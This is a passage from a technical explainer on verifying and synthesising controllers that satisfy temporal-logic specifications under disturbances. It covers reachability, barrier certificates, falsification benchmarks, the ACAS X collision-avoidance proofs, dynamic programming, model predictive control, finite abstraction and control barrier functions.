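The rules for the satisfaction margin apply to a single trajectory, and a reachable set no longer shows which states belong to the same one. For "always" this doesn't matter:

min over d of (min over t of μ(x(t))) = min over t of (min over d of μ(x(t)))

Both sides equal the smallest value of μ at any moment on any trajectory. The right-hand side depends only on the reachable set at each moment, so the result for "always" is exact as long as those sets are exact. The same argument applies to "and", which also takes a minimum.

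"Eventually" takes a maximum over time, and the order then matters:

min over d of (max over t of μ(x(t))) ≥ max over t of (min over d of μ(x(t)))

The best moment can differ between trajectories on the left, but a single moment has to work for all of them on the right. The drone described earlier crosses its zone early in a tailwind and late in a headwind, so it passes on the left and fails on the right.

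"Or" has the same problem. After one step, the car in the lane example is somewhere between −0.1 and 0.1. The requirement "x ≤ 0.05 or x ≥ −0.05" can't fail, since every number satisfies at least one of the inequalities, and its worst-case margin is 0.05. But neither inequality holds for the whole set. Some positions violate the first by up to 0.05 and others violate the second by up to 0.05, so evaluating the formula on the set gives −0.05, which is a valid lower bound on the margin but has the wrong sign.

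Some methods compute both the smallest and largest possible margins. *pacSTL* (2025) describes interval STL, which gives each formula an interval of possible margins instead of a single number. In the example, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.15. It contains zero, so the verdict is neither true nor false.

Kochdumper and Bak remove this loss by recording where each state came from. In the lane example, the position after one step is 0.1α, where α is the first gust as a fraction of its maximum. The first half of the requirement fails when α is above 0.5, and the second half fails when α is below −0.5. An "or" fails only where both halves fail, so the computer intersects the two ranges of α. They don't overlap, which proves the requirement. An "and" fails where either half fails, so the computer takes the union instead. In larger problems, there is one α for each generator of the starting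 set and more for the disturbance at every time step. The ranges then become polytopes (regions with flat sides).

### Refining until there is an answer

When a result is undecided, an engineer normally shortens the time step and tries again, but it's hard to predict how the resulting tighter set will affect a complicated formula. Kochdumper and Bak automated this loop for linear systems. Their program starts with one step that covers the whole time horizon and tries to prove the specification φ. If that fails, it looks for a starting state and a disturbance signal that definitely satisfy "not φ", and if it finds them, it returns the trajectory as a counterexample. If neither attempt works, it halves the time step and repeats.

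Kochdumper and Bak prove that the errors all shrink to zero with the time step, so the loop finishes unless the reachable set lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. The program returns only yes or no, but an engineer can recover the margin by tightening every inequality by some amount c and rerunning the program. If the tighter formula holds, ρ* is at least c.

In one test, a mobile robot must visit one zone in the first 4 seconds and another exactly 6 seconds later, while always avoiding a third. Its starting position is uncertain by 0.1 metres in each direction, and disturbances of up to 0.1 m/s² act on it. The reachable set never fits entirely inside the first zone, so an older method that checks whole sets rejects the robot however fine the time step. The new program proved the robot safe in 2.89 seconds.

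Kochdumper and Bak also took six large benchmarks from a verification competition and wrote one true and one false specification for each, deliberately close to the boundary between true and false. The program decided all twelve in under a minute each. The largest benchmark, a heat-flow model with 1,000 states, took 53 seconds for the true specification and 51 for the false one. That model has an uncertain starting state but no disturbance input, so its result is limited evidence about large systems under continual disturbance. The two benchmarks with an input had 48 and 200 states and one input each, and took between 18 and 60 seconds.

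Most vehicles are also nonlinear. The image of a zonotope under a nonlinear equation usually isn't a zonotope, so programs need more flexible shapes. Several programs compute enclosures for nonlinear systems, and *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) compares five of them on seven benchmarks, three of which also involve switching between modes. But Kochdumper and Bak know of no automatic tuning method for nonlinear systems that guarantees convergence to the exact set, so the final answer for a nonlinear vehicle can be "undecided" even when ρ* is well above zero.

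### Barrier certificates

Reachability programs normally stop at a final time. For a requirement that must hold forever, an engineer can try to find a boundary that no trajectory crosses. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced this method in 2004. A barrier certificate for a fixed closed-loop system x' = f(x, K(x), d) is a smooth function B with three properties:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every state where the system may start.
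- B(x) > 0 at every state that breaks the requirement.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, the rate of change ∇B(x) · f(x, K(x), d) is negative for every d in D.

A trajectory starts where B is zero or less. To reach a forbidden state, it would have to pass through a point where B is zero and rising, and the last property rules that out.

The earlier system x' = −x + d, with d between −0.5 and 0.5, starts at 0 and must keep |x| ≤ 0.8. The function B(x) = x² − 0.36 is zero at x = ±0.6, and its rate of change is 2x(−x + d) = −2x² + 2xd. At x = ±0.6 the first term is −0.72 and the second is at most 0.6, so B falls at a rate of at least 0.12 for every allowed disturbance. The state therefore stays between −0.6 and 0.6, and the worst-case margin is at least 0.2.

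The true value is 0.3, because a constant disturbance of 0.5 pushes x towards 0.5 and no further. A boundary at 0.51 would also have worked, giving a lower bound of 0.29. A boundary at 0.45 would fail, since the disturbance can push the state across it.

The check needs no simulation or time steps, but B is hard to find. Engineers often write it as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and use an optimisation program to try to find coefficients that meet the three conditions. The computation required grows quickly with the number of states and the degree of the polynomial. If the search fails, the system may still be safe, with a barrier of some shape the engineer didn't try. Hamilton-Jacobi value functions give the exact boundary, but the computation they require grows even faster with the number of states.

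### Searching for a violation

Falsification searches for the disturbance that makes ρ as small as possible. It needs only a simulator and a formula, so it works on models whose equations are too complicated for a proof or are kept secret.

A disturbance signal has infinitely many values, but an optimiser can handle only finitely many, so the run is usually divided into segments with the disturbance held constant in each. In one standard benchmark, five cars drive in a line, and the program controls the throttle and brake of the first. A run lasts 100 seconds and is divided into 20 segments of 5 seconds. Each segment has one throttle value and one brake value, so each disturbance signal is a list of 40 numbers. The program simulates one list, computes its margin, uses the result to choose another, and stops when it finds a negative margin.

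Testing random sequences of disturbances is a poor way to find the worst case. Over three steps of the lane example, the worst margin is 0.125. Drawing each gust uniformly from −0.1 to 0.1 gives a margin within 0.005 of that only about once in 24,000 runs, because all three gusts have to be strong and push the same way. An optimiser does better by trying more disturbances similar to those that have already produced low margins.

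The margin sometimes gives the program little guidance. One requirement for a car's automatic transmission reads "if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the car's speed stays below 35 for the first 4". To violate it, the car must go fast while the engine turns slowly. The margin of "if A then B" is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B). When the engine peaks at 3,500, −ρ(A) is 500, while ρ(B) can be at most 35. The margin is therefore 500 however fast the car goes, so the program gets no information about the car's speed until it has brought the engine's peak almost down to 3,000.

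A genuine violation proves that the controller fails its specification in that model, but someone should replay a reported violation to confirm it. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round of a yearly falsification competition, in which an independent checker replays the submitted disturbances where it can. The checker failed to confirm some violations from one program, which examines signals only at discrete times and can miss what happens between them. It also rejected valid inputs just below a throttle limit of 61.2 degrees, because the file format had rounded them up to the limit.

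### What the competition found

Eight programs took part in 2026, each with its own way of choosing the next disturbance. ForeSee explores the parts of a formula as a tree and uses an evolutionary optimiser on each part, which avoids comparing engine speeds with road speeds. Ψ-TaLiRo uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the margins found so far and simulates disturbances likely to give a low margin under that model. CRLFal trains a reinforcement learning agent to produce the disturbance step by step. GLLMPro, a newcomer, uses GPT-5 to suggest promising disturbances from the requirement, the names of the inputs and the margins of earlier runs.

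The rules allowed 1,500 simulations per trial and ten trials per requirement. The table shows how many trials found a violation when all programs had to use the same form of input signal. The mean number of simulations in the successful trials is in brackets.

| Requirement | Random | ForeSee | Ψ-TaLiRo | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0/10 | 8/10 (473) | 5/10 (1,132) | 10/10 (31) | 10/10 (1) |
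| Engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 s | 10/10 (19) | 7/10 (52) | 10/10 (14) | 10/10 (21) | 10/10 (1) |
| After a shift into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | 10/10 (48) | 10/10 (40) | 10/10 (37) | 10/10 (23) | 10/10 (161) |
| Nested requirement on the gaps between the five cars | 10/10 (37) | 10/10 (52) | 10/10 (32) | 10/10 (4.5) | 7/10 (251) |

GLLMPro found a violation of each of the first two requirements on its first attempt in every trial. Its prompts keep the original signal names, so a language model can guess with little search that full throttle and no brake will make a car go fast. The benchmarks have also been public for years and may have been in GPT-5's training data. On the gear-shift requirement, where everyday knowledge about cars helps less, GLLMPro needed more than three times as many simulations as random search.

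The results also depend on the form of the input. When each program could use its own form, random search found a violation of a similar requirement for first gear in one of ten trials. With the prescribed form, in which throttle and brake jump to new values no more than once every five seconds, it found one in all ten, after 21 simulations on average. Khandait and colleagues do not name a best program, partly because some programs need tuning for each problem and several were run on only some of the requirements.

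Nobody found a disturbance that pushed the pressure in a steam condenser outside the required range of 87 to 87.5 between 30 and 35 seconds. The controller may be safe, or the disturbances that cause a violation may be rare.

Another benchmark shows how misleading a failed search can be. It simulates an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system from a range of starting attitudes. Part-X, a method that also estimates what share of the possible inputs cause a violation, found no crash in ten trials, and its 95% upper confidence bound on that share was zero. Four other search methods each found a crash in all ten trials, after an average of 46 to 389 simulations, although the independent checker doesn't yet support this model. On one of the car-chasing requirements, Part-X found violations in at least nine of ten trials and still returned an upper bound of zero. Even a correct bound of this kind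 would not establish robust satisfaction, because a requirement is not robustly satisfied if even one possible disturbance violates it.

### Looking for likely failures

A worst-case search often returns an unlikely disturbance, such as a driver who alternates between full throttle and full brake. Adaptive stress testing, which Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 for aircraft collision avoidance, looks for the most probable failure. The engineer supplies a probability distribution for the disturbance. At each step of the simulation, a search algorithm or a reinforcement learning agent chooses a disturbance and receives the logarithm of its probability as a reward. A run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty, which is smaller if the system came close to failing. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely sequence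 that ends in failure earns the highest total reward.

In the lane example, suppose the car must stay within 0.12 metres for three steps, and that the gusts are independent with the same bell-shaped distribution around zero. The worst-case disturbance is 0.1 in every step, which puts the car 0.175 metres off centre. The most likely failure involves weaker gusts of about 0.023, 0.046 and 0.091, which just bring the car to the limit. The last gust is the strongest because the controller has had no time to correct it.

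This information helps an engineer decide which failure to fix first. As a bound, it is no more useful than any other simulation. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* reports that, in road traffic, the method tends to return crashes that the tested car couldn't have avoided and to find the same kind of crash repeatedly. The paper addresses this by building knowledge about driving into the reward.

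### The ACAS X collision-avoidance system

Aircraft collision avoidance is one of the few industrial cases in which researchers have applied a proof to the actual product. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X to replace the collision avoidance system on today's airliners. ACAS X tells the pilot to climb, descend or refrain from either, but never to turn. Its designers built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and used it to compute a huge table of scores for each piece of advice, balancing the risk of collision against needless alerts. The system is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

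*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) gives a formula, for each piece of advice, that describes the situations in which following it avoids a near collision. The researchers took this approach because the table was too large to verify directly. They proved the formulas correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The proof covers every way the pilot might comply and any number of changes of advice, provided each new piece of advice satisfies its own formula. This reduces infinitely many possible futures to one arithmetic check per table entry, which the researchers ran on all 648,591,384,375 entries.

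The proof depends on these assumptions:

- The system knows the position and velocity of both aircraft exactly.
- The other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line at constant speed, with no turn and no change in its rate of climb.
- The pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn or change its horizontal speed.
- The pilot starts to comply within a set delay, at an acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity. The designers' figure for the delay is 5 seconds, or 3 seconds and a third of gravity when the system strengthens earlier advice. Until then the pilot may accelerate up or down at up to a third of gravity.

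With a pilot delay of 3 seconds, 15.2 billion entries (2.3%) were counterexamples, where the table's advice failed the check but other advice would have passed. With no delay, there were 15.6 billion (2.4%). The remaining 97.7% or so are not all safe, because they include situations in which no advice passes. A longer version of the work, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), also reports about 15 billion counterexamples, but explains that this check covered only the roughly 196 billion entries with no earlier advice in force, which makes the share nearer 8%. In a further 10 to 13 billion entries, no advice passed.

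In one counterexample, two aircraft approach head-on, 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at the same rate. If neither changes course, they reach the same altitude while still more than 1,800 feet apart horizontally, and are about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they pass. But the table's advice is "do not climb", so the pilot levels off, gaining another 155 feet before the climb stops. When the aircraft pass, the intruder has descended 1,111 feet and they are only 67 feet apart vertically. Jeannin and colleagues traced the error largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, which the developers then began improving.

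Unlike a violation from a simulator, a counterexample of this kind doesn't prove that the system fails. The formulas are sufficient for safety but not necessary, and they assume that the pilot follows the same advice forever, whereas ACAS X can revise its advice every second. When the researchers simulated many of the counterexamples with the full system, it resolved a large number of them with later advice. Jeannin and colleagues therefore derived new formulas that allow one correction. The count fell from about 15 billion to between 32 and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. A slower pilot can reduce the count, because an entry counts only if better advice existed, and with a slow pilot there may be none.

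The remaining entries are more worrying. In one, both aircraft are descending, and the intruder is 300 feet above and descending faster. The table's instruction is to keep descending, after which no later instruction can prevent a near collision. An immediate instruction to climb would have prevented it.

A perfect result in this comparison would still not have verified ACAS X. For situations between table entries, the system blends the scores of neighbouring entries, and the resulting advice can differ from the advice at all of them. The comparison also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight for nearby ground and for coordination with other equipped aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test of the table rather than a verification.

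The disturbances in the proof also include a wide range of pilot responses but only one intruder behaviour, so the proof does not cover an intruder that levels off or turns. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, replaced that assumption with a game in which the intruder may manoeuvre freely within limits. They proved conditions under which the pilot's own aircraft can always avoid a collision. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable than the pilot's aircraft.

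## How is a controller built to withstand every disturbance?

To build a controller, engineers have to find commands that keep the worst-case margin positive. They mainly use dynamic programming, repeated optimisation while the system runs, reduction to a finite game, or control barrier functions.

Consider a robot that balances on two wheels and leans x degrees from the vertical. In each time step, gravity doubles the lean, the motors change it by up to 2 degrees, and a gust changes it by up to 0.5 degrees:

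x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) + d(k),  |u(k)| ≤ 2,  |d(k)| ≤ 0.5

The robot must never lean by more than 3 degrees. At 2 degrees it is within the limit, but it may already be too late to keep it there. Gravity doubles the lean to 4 degrees, the motors bring it back to 2, and a gust raises it to 2.5. Another step like this takes the lean to 3.5 degrees. The controller therefore has to detect dangerous states while the lean is still within the limit.

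### Dynamic programming

Dynamic programming finds these states by working backwards from the end of the task. Let g(x) be the margin at state x, which here is 3 − |x|, and let f be the one-step model. At the final step N, the value function V(N, x) equals g(x). At every earlier step,

V(k, x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(k+1, f(x, u, d)) }

The controller chooses the command u with the best worst-case outcome. V is the smaller of that outcome and the current margin, because an "always" requirement is scored by its lowest margin over time. The maximum over commands comes before the minimum over disturbances because the controller commits to u before the gust arrives.

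For the balancing robot, V is zero or more at these leans:

| Steps left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest safe lean (degrees) | 3 | 2.25 | 1.875 | 1.6875 | 1.5 |

With one step left, a lean of 2.25 degrees doubles to 4.5, the motors reduce it to 2.5, and the worst gust brings it to exactly 3. A lean of 1.5 degrees returns to 1.5 after doubling, full correction and the worst gust, so the robot can stay up forever. The robust safe set is therefore the range from −1.5 to 1.5 degrees. The states outside it form the backward reachable set of the failure region, because some sequence of gusts can force a fall from any of them. The calculation also produces the controller, which applies the u that achieved the maximum at each state.

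In continuous time, the recursion becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

min{ g(x) − V, ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0,  V(x, T) = g(x)

The term ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. At each point, either V equals g, so the margin will never get lower than it is now, or V stays constant while both sides play their best moves. V often has kinks, where it has no gradient, such as at states where swerving left and swerving right are equally good. Mathematicians therefore use a weaker notion of solution that still makes sense at kinks, called the viscosity solution. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) proves that the value function is the equation's only viscosity solution.

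"Eventually" and "until" have similar recursions. Write "next" for the max-min term above, q for the margin of the condition that must hold throughout, and r for the margin of reaching the target:

| Requirement | V at each earlier step | V at the final step |
|---|---|---|
| Always q | min{q, next} | q |
| Eventually r | max{r, next} | r |
| q until r | min{q, max{r, next}} | min{q, r} |

Engineers call the last of these a reach-avoid problem. Tumova and colleagues credit 2018 work by Chen and colleagues with connecting temporal operators to reachability in this way.

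### Combining requirements

On a single trajectory, the margin of "A and B" is the smaller of the two margins. However, combining value functions in the same way can give the wrong answer.

Take the drone from the earlier example, which must choose one command for the next second while wind moves it by up to 1 metre either way. If it flies right at full speed, even the strongest opposing wind leaves it at 0, so it is guaranteed to stay to the right of −0.5 metres with a margin of 0.5. Flying left at full speed guarantees, with the same margin, that it stays to the left of 0.5 metres. The value function for each requirement assumes the best command for that requirement, but the drone can carry out only one command, and none guarantees both. The best worst-case margin for the pair is −0.5.

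"Or" can lead to the opposite error, because a controller can sometimes guarantee that at least one of two options is met without being able to guarantee either one alone. Hirsch and colleagues give the example x' = u + d, with the control u between 0 and 1, the disturbance d between −1 and 1, and a start at −2. The system must either enter the zone between −1 and 1 within 4 seconds or be below 1 at the end. A constant disturbance of −1 keeps it out of the zone, and a constant disturbance of +1 takes it to 2 or beyond by the end, so the controller can't guarantee either option. But every trajectory satisfies the combined task, because any trajectory that ends at 1 or above has to cross the zone on the way.

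The error with "or" is safe because it only rejects states from which the controller would have succeeded, but the error with "and" is dangerous because it accepts states from which the controller can fail. Researchers call the error with "and" the leaking corner problem.

*Guaranteed Completion of Complex Tasks via Temporal Logic Trees and Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Jiang, Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that detects when a computed set of states might be too large. The method turns the formula into a tree and computes a set of states for each part, using reachability for the temporal operators, intersections for "and" and unions for "or". The algorithm labels each set as exact, possibly too large or possibly too small. "Not" swaps the last two labels, and "and" makes a set possibly too large. The algorithm rejects a tree whose final set might be too large,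 but it doesn't repair the tree.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on a simulated car with five state variables that had to park within 30 seconds by driving either left or right around a car park. Building the tree took 65 seconds, and computing the permitted steering and acceleration took 18 milliseconds on average. When an obstacle blocked the left route, the program removed that branch of the tree, and the car took the other route without a new reachability calculation. The model has no disturbances, so this test doesn't establish robust satisfaction. Their result that "or" is exact also doesn't carry over to disturbed systems, as the example from Hirsch and colleagues shows.

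For some combinations of tasks, engineers can get an exact answer by linking value functions. Suppose a drone must stay in a corridor for 10 seconds and then dock within another 5. The engineer first solves the docking problem, whose value at the 10-second mark is the best docking margin the drone can still guarantee from each position. The engineer then uses that value as the final score in the corridor problem, so the drone leaves the corridor only at positions from which it can dock. Hirsch and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the later task can be almost anything.

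Linking also works when the drone may visit the zones in any order. To visit zones A and B, the drone must reach either a point in A from which it can still get to B, or a point in B from which it can still get to A. This takes three value functions: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for the pair. With n zones there are 2^n − 1 combinations of zones still to visit, so ten zones need 1,023 value functions.

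The number of state variables is usually a more serious limit. A computer normally stores V on a grid, and with 100 points per dimension, the three-state car-following model needs a million points. Four states need 10^8 points and six need 10^12. At four bytes per point, storing V for a single moment in time takes 400 megabytes with four states and 4 terabytes with six. The computer also has to compare commands and disturbances at every point. Neural networks can represent V without a grid, but the result must be proved correct separately.

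### Optimising a plan while the system runs

In model predictive control, the controller measures the state at each time step, plans a sequence of commands over a limited horizon, applies the first command, and plans again. This avoids computing a command for every possible state. The planner usually uses a linear model in discrete time.

To include an STL formula, the planner adds binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1. Take F[2,5] (g ≥ 10), with the gap g measured once a second. The planner adds one variable z_k for each of the four moments and imposes

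g_k − 10 ≥ −M(1 − z_k) for k = 2, 3, 4, 5,  and z_2 + z_3 + z_4 + z_5 ≥ 1

where M is larger than any possible shortfall. If z_k is 1, the gap must be at least 10 metres at moment k. If it is 0, the inequality has no effect. The sum forces at least one variable to be 1, as "eventually" requires. "Always" needs all of them to be 1, and more complicated formulas nest these constraints. A standard mixed-integer solver can then find the best plan, although the time it needs can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables.

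This encoding doesn't guarantee that the formula will hold under disturbances. Sadraddini and Belta (2015), in *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control*, add this guarantee by constraint tightening. They rewrite the formula without "not", so that its margin can't fall when the margin of one of its inequalities rises. For each inequality at each future step, they compute the most that disturbances could reduce its margin, and they require the plan to satisfy the formula after these reductions. The resulting problem has the same form as one without disturbances and is about as hard to solve.

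Sadraddini and Belta tested this on a system with a position and a velocity. In every five consecutive steps, the position had to be between 2 and 4 at least once and between −4 and −2 at least once. With disturbances of up to 0.2 in each state variable, a planner that ignored them sometimes broke the requirement. The robust planner satisfied it throughout a 30-step simulation and took less than 0.1 seconds per step.

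The robust planner found no plan that satisfied the requirement with disturbances of up to 0.5. In this model, disturbances can shift the position by 2.5 times their limit within two steps. A limit of 0.2 gives a shift of 0.5, so the zone from 2 to 4 shrinks to the range from 2.5 to 3.5. A limit of 0.5 gives a shift of 1.25, so the planner would have to aim above 3.25 and below 2.75 at once. When no robust plan exists, the program chooses a plan that violates the tightened constraints as little as possible.

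Sadraddini and Belta prove that the system meets its specification if the solver finds a plan at every step, but they don't prove that the solver will always find one.

Tightening is also cautious because it predicts the effect of disturbances as if the controller would never correct them. Frick, Wood and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Control Policies given Formal Specifications in Uncertain Environments*, plan the corrections too. Each command in their plan is a fixed number plus a weighted sum of the disturbances measured so far, and the solver chooses both the numbers and the weights. To adapt one of their examples, suppose a vehicle must stay in a zone 4 metres wide that moves up to 1 metre left or right at each step. The rule "move as far as the zone just moved" always works, whereas a fixed plan eventually fails because the zone can drift either way.

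Planning these corrections takes more computation. In a simulated motorway test, a car had to change lanes to escape a faster truck behind it. The truck's starting distance was uncertain by 10.5 metres, and the two cars in the other lane were driving at uncertain speeds between 93.4 and 106.6 km/h. Frick and colleagues found a fixed plan in 0.4 seconds and a plan with feedback in 17.3 seconds, which is too long to plan a 4-second manoeuvre while driving. Both plans used 273 binary variables, but feedback increased the number of continuous variables from 4,198 to 35,338. With feedback, the car reached the other lane one step sooner, after 2.6 seconds instead of 2.8, and generally needed less control effort.

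The plan is still conservative, because the solver must choose the binary variables before it knows the disturbance. As in set-based verification, the plan must satisfy every "or" through the same option and every "eventually" at the same moment, whatever the disturbance. In another example from Frick and colleagues, a vehicle that stands still is always in either the left or the right half of a moving zone. But their method finds no fixed plan, because such a plan would have to specify the half in advance.

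Vasumathi Raman and colleagues proposed another approach, counterexample-guided synthesis, in 2015. The planner starts with a short list of disturbance signals and finds a plan that works for all of them. A second optimisation then searches for a disturbance that breaks the plan. If it finds one, the planner adds that disturbance to the list and plans again. If a complete search finds none, the plan is robust. This avoids tightening every inequality separately, but Sadraddini and Belta object that the loop may never finish and that each added disturbance enlarges the planning problem.

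For larger systems, *Interval Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Optimal Control* (Baird and Coogan) replaces each state variable with a lower and an upper bound. The method computes each new lower bound from the previous lower bounds where the model's coefficients are positive and from the previous upper bounds where they are negative, and does the reverse for upper bounds. A single simulation with twice as many variables then gives a box containing every state the disturbances could produce. The planner evaluates the formula with interval arithmetic and requires the lower end of the resulting margin interval to be at least zero.

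The test case is a small airship with 12 state variables on a 20-second mission, divided into 80 steps. It has to reach a target zone, stay there for 1.5 to 3 seconds, visit charging stations and return to its starting zone. The width of the target zone is uncertain, between 0.5 and 0.7 metres. The planner must assume the smallest zone to guarantee that the airship stays long enough, and the largest to guarantee that it leaves in time. Interval STL automatically uses the appropriate bound for each requirement.

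The solver took 126 seconds to produce the plan, which had a guaranteed margin of 0. A separate calculation also gave a worst-case margin of 0, so using intervals did not weaken the guarantee in this case. Over ten starting positions, planning took 242 seconds on average with all the uncertainty and 113 seconds without any. Baird and Coogan computed the plan before the mission. They also had to add feedback and change coordinates to stop the boxes from growing out of control, even though disturbances changed the velocities by no more than 0.0002 per step.

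### Turning the system into a finite game

Finite abstraction, also called symbolic abstraction, divides the state space into cells and treats each cell as a position in a two-player game. The controller chooses a command, and the opponent then chooses the next cell from those the system could reach. Computers can solve such games exactly, even for requirements with no time limit.

For the balancing robot, three cells are enough: −1.5 to −0.5 degrees, −0.5 to 0.5, and 0.5 to 1.5. From the right-hand cell, gravity doubles the lean to between 1 and 3 degrees. The command u = −2 shifts this range to between −1 and 1, and gusts widen it to between −1.5 and 1.5, so the next state is in one of the three cells. The command 0 leads to the same range from the middle cell, and +2 does so from the left-hand one. These three calculations prove that the commands keep the robot up forever.

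The list of possible next cells must include every cell the robot can reach from any point in its current cell under any allowed disturbance. Suppose an engineer uses two larger cells, from −1.5 to 0 and from 0 to 1.5, and leaves out the gusts. Without gusts, the command −1.5 keeps every state in the right-hand cell between −1.5 and 1.5, so the robot counts as safe in the game. But a robot at 1.5 degrees can reach 2 after a gust, and further gusts can then make it fall.

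With the gusts included, the two-cell game has the opposite problem. It yields no controller, because the possible next states span 4 degrees and the safe range spans only 3, yet the three-cell version shows that a controller exists. A coarse abstraction can therefore miss a controller, but any controller it does yield will meet the specification as long as the abstraction's transitions cover every possible next state.

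The computer translates a temporal logic formula into an automaton, a machine that tracks progress through the task. One of its states might mean "charger visited, kitchen still to come". Each position in the game then consists of a cell and an automaton state, so the controller can use different commands in the same cell at different stages of the task. Tumova and colleagues note that the size of the automaton for a game against disturbances can be doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formula. Engineers often use restricted forms of LTL to avoid this.

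If an abstraction finds no controller, the engineer can try smaller cells, but without further theory there is no way to know when to stop. Liu (2019), in *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications*, proves that sufficiently small cells settle a slightly relaxed question. The engineer chooses two disturbance limits, δ₁ and a larger δ₂, and a small distance ε. The algorithm always finishes with one of two results:

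- It constructs a controller that satisfies the specification under every disturbance up to δ₁.
- It proves that no controller with the same sampling period can satisfy a stricter specification, with its regions tightened by ε, under every disturbance up to δ₂.

The balancing robot shows why the theorem needs a gap between δ₁ and δ₂. If gusts can reach 1 degree but no more, the robot can stay up from any lean between −1 and 1 degree. If they can be any stronger, no controller can keep it up forever. No grid is fine enough to prove that the robot can stay up when the limit is exactly 1 degree, because with cells of width w, the possible next states cover 2 + 2w degrees, which is more than the safe range of 2 degrees.

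Even with the theorem, the computation can be impractically large. Liu's example is a car described by its heading and its position in a 10-by-10 area. With ε = 0.1 and δ₂ = 0.1, the paper's formulas require a sampling period of at most about 0.06 and suggest a cell size that gives about ten billion cells. Liu acknowledges that the bounds are conservative, so a well-designed abstraction may need far fewer.

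*Reachability-based Control Synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ren and Jungers, 2021) uses zonotopes as cells for linear systems and assigns each cell part of the task's time limit. In each cell, a local controller follows a planned trajectory and uses feedback to correct for disturbances. The method covers only "always" and "eventually" requirements joined by "and".

### Robust control barrier functions

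A barrier certificate proves that a given controller never crosses a boundary. A control barrier function does the same job before the controller exists, by requiring that some command can always prevent a crossing. The engineer chooses a smooth function h that is negative at every unsafe state and checks that, wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

max over u of min over d of ∇h(x) · f(x, u, d) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality limits how fast h can fall. The limit tightens as h approaches zero, and at zero h can't fall at all. A controller keeps the system in the set where h ≥ 0 if its commands satisfy the inequality and vary smoothly enough with the state.

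Many vehicle models have the form x' = a(x) + B(x)u + E(x)d, with a disturbance of length at most δ. For these, the command must satisfy

∇h · (a + Bu) − δ ‖∇h · E‖ ≥ −α(h)

The subtracted term is the fastest rate at which a disturbance can reduce h. The inequality is linear in u, so a small computer can find the permitted command closest to the one the driver or planner wanted, which is how safety filters often work.

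For example, a car drives towards a stationary obstacle at a speed v of up to 30 m/s, with g metres to go. It can brake at 6 m/s², but a slope or tailwind can reduce this deceleration by up to 1 m/s². The model is g' = −v and v' = u + d, where u is the acceleration set by the controller and d is the disturbance. In the worst case, the car slows at only 5 m/s² and needs v²/10 metres to stop.

Suppose the engineer tries h = g − 6v, which keeps the car at least six seconds from the obstacle at its current speed. Under full braking and the worst disturbance, h changes at a rate of −v + 30, which isn't negative at any permitted speed. The function is therefore valid, but it requires a gap of 180 metres at 30 m/s, where 90 would be enough, and 60 metres at 10 m/s, where 10 would be enough. The six seconds can't be reduced, because the inequality would then fail at high speeds.

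This loss is typical because the engineer has to choose the form of h in advance. A barrier function can certify at most the robust safe set, which is the largest set in which any controller can keep the system. In this example, h = g − v²/10 gives exactly that set, but nobody knows the corresponding formula for an aircraft or a robot arm.

Combining barrier functions leads to the same problem as combining value functions. Even if each function allows some command at every state, there may be states where no single command satisfies them all.

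Time limits require a function that changes over time. Suppose a drone starts up to 30 metres from the centre of a zone and must be within 2 metres of it after 10 seconds. The engineer lets the permitted distance shrink from 30 metres to 2 at 2.8 metres per second. If the drone flies at 5 metres per second and the wind is at most 1 metre per second, it can approach at 4 metres per second or more, so it can always stay within the shrinking limit. Lars Lindemann and Dimos Dimarogonas developed this idea in 2018 for a restricted part of STL. A fixed schedule also makes the method more conservative, because it rules out routes that first move away from the target.

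### Choosing a method

| Method | System size | Requirements | Why it may reject a feasible task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | Usually up to about five states on a grid; handles nonlinear models | "Always", "eventually" and "until" exactly; some combinations through linked value functions | Grid error, and any shortcut used to combine requirements |
| Repeated optimisation | Twelve states in the airship example; mostly linear models | STL with finite time limits, including nested operators | Separate worst cases for each inequality, and choices fixed before the disturbance is known |
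| Finite abstraction | Usually a few states; handles nonlinear models | Full LTL, including tasks that repeat forever | Transitions that a cell allows but the real system can't make |
| Control barrier functions | No grid, so potentially many states, if someone can find a valid h | "Always", and a restricted part of STL | The chosen form of h, and any fixed schedule for reaching targets |

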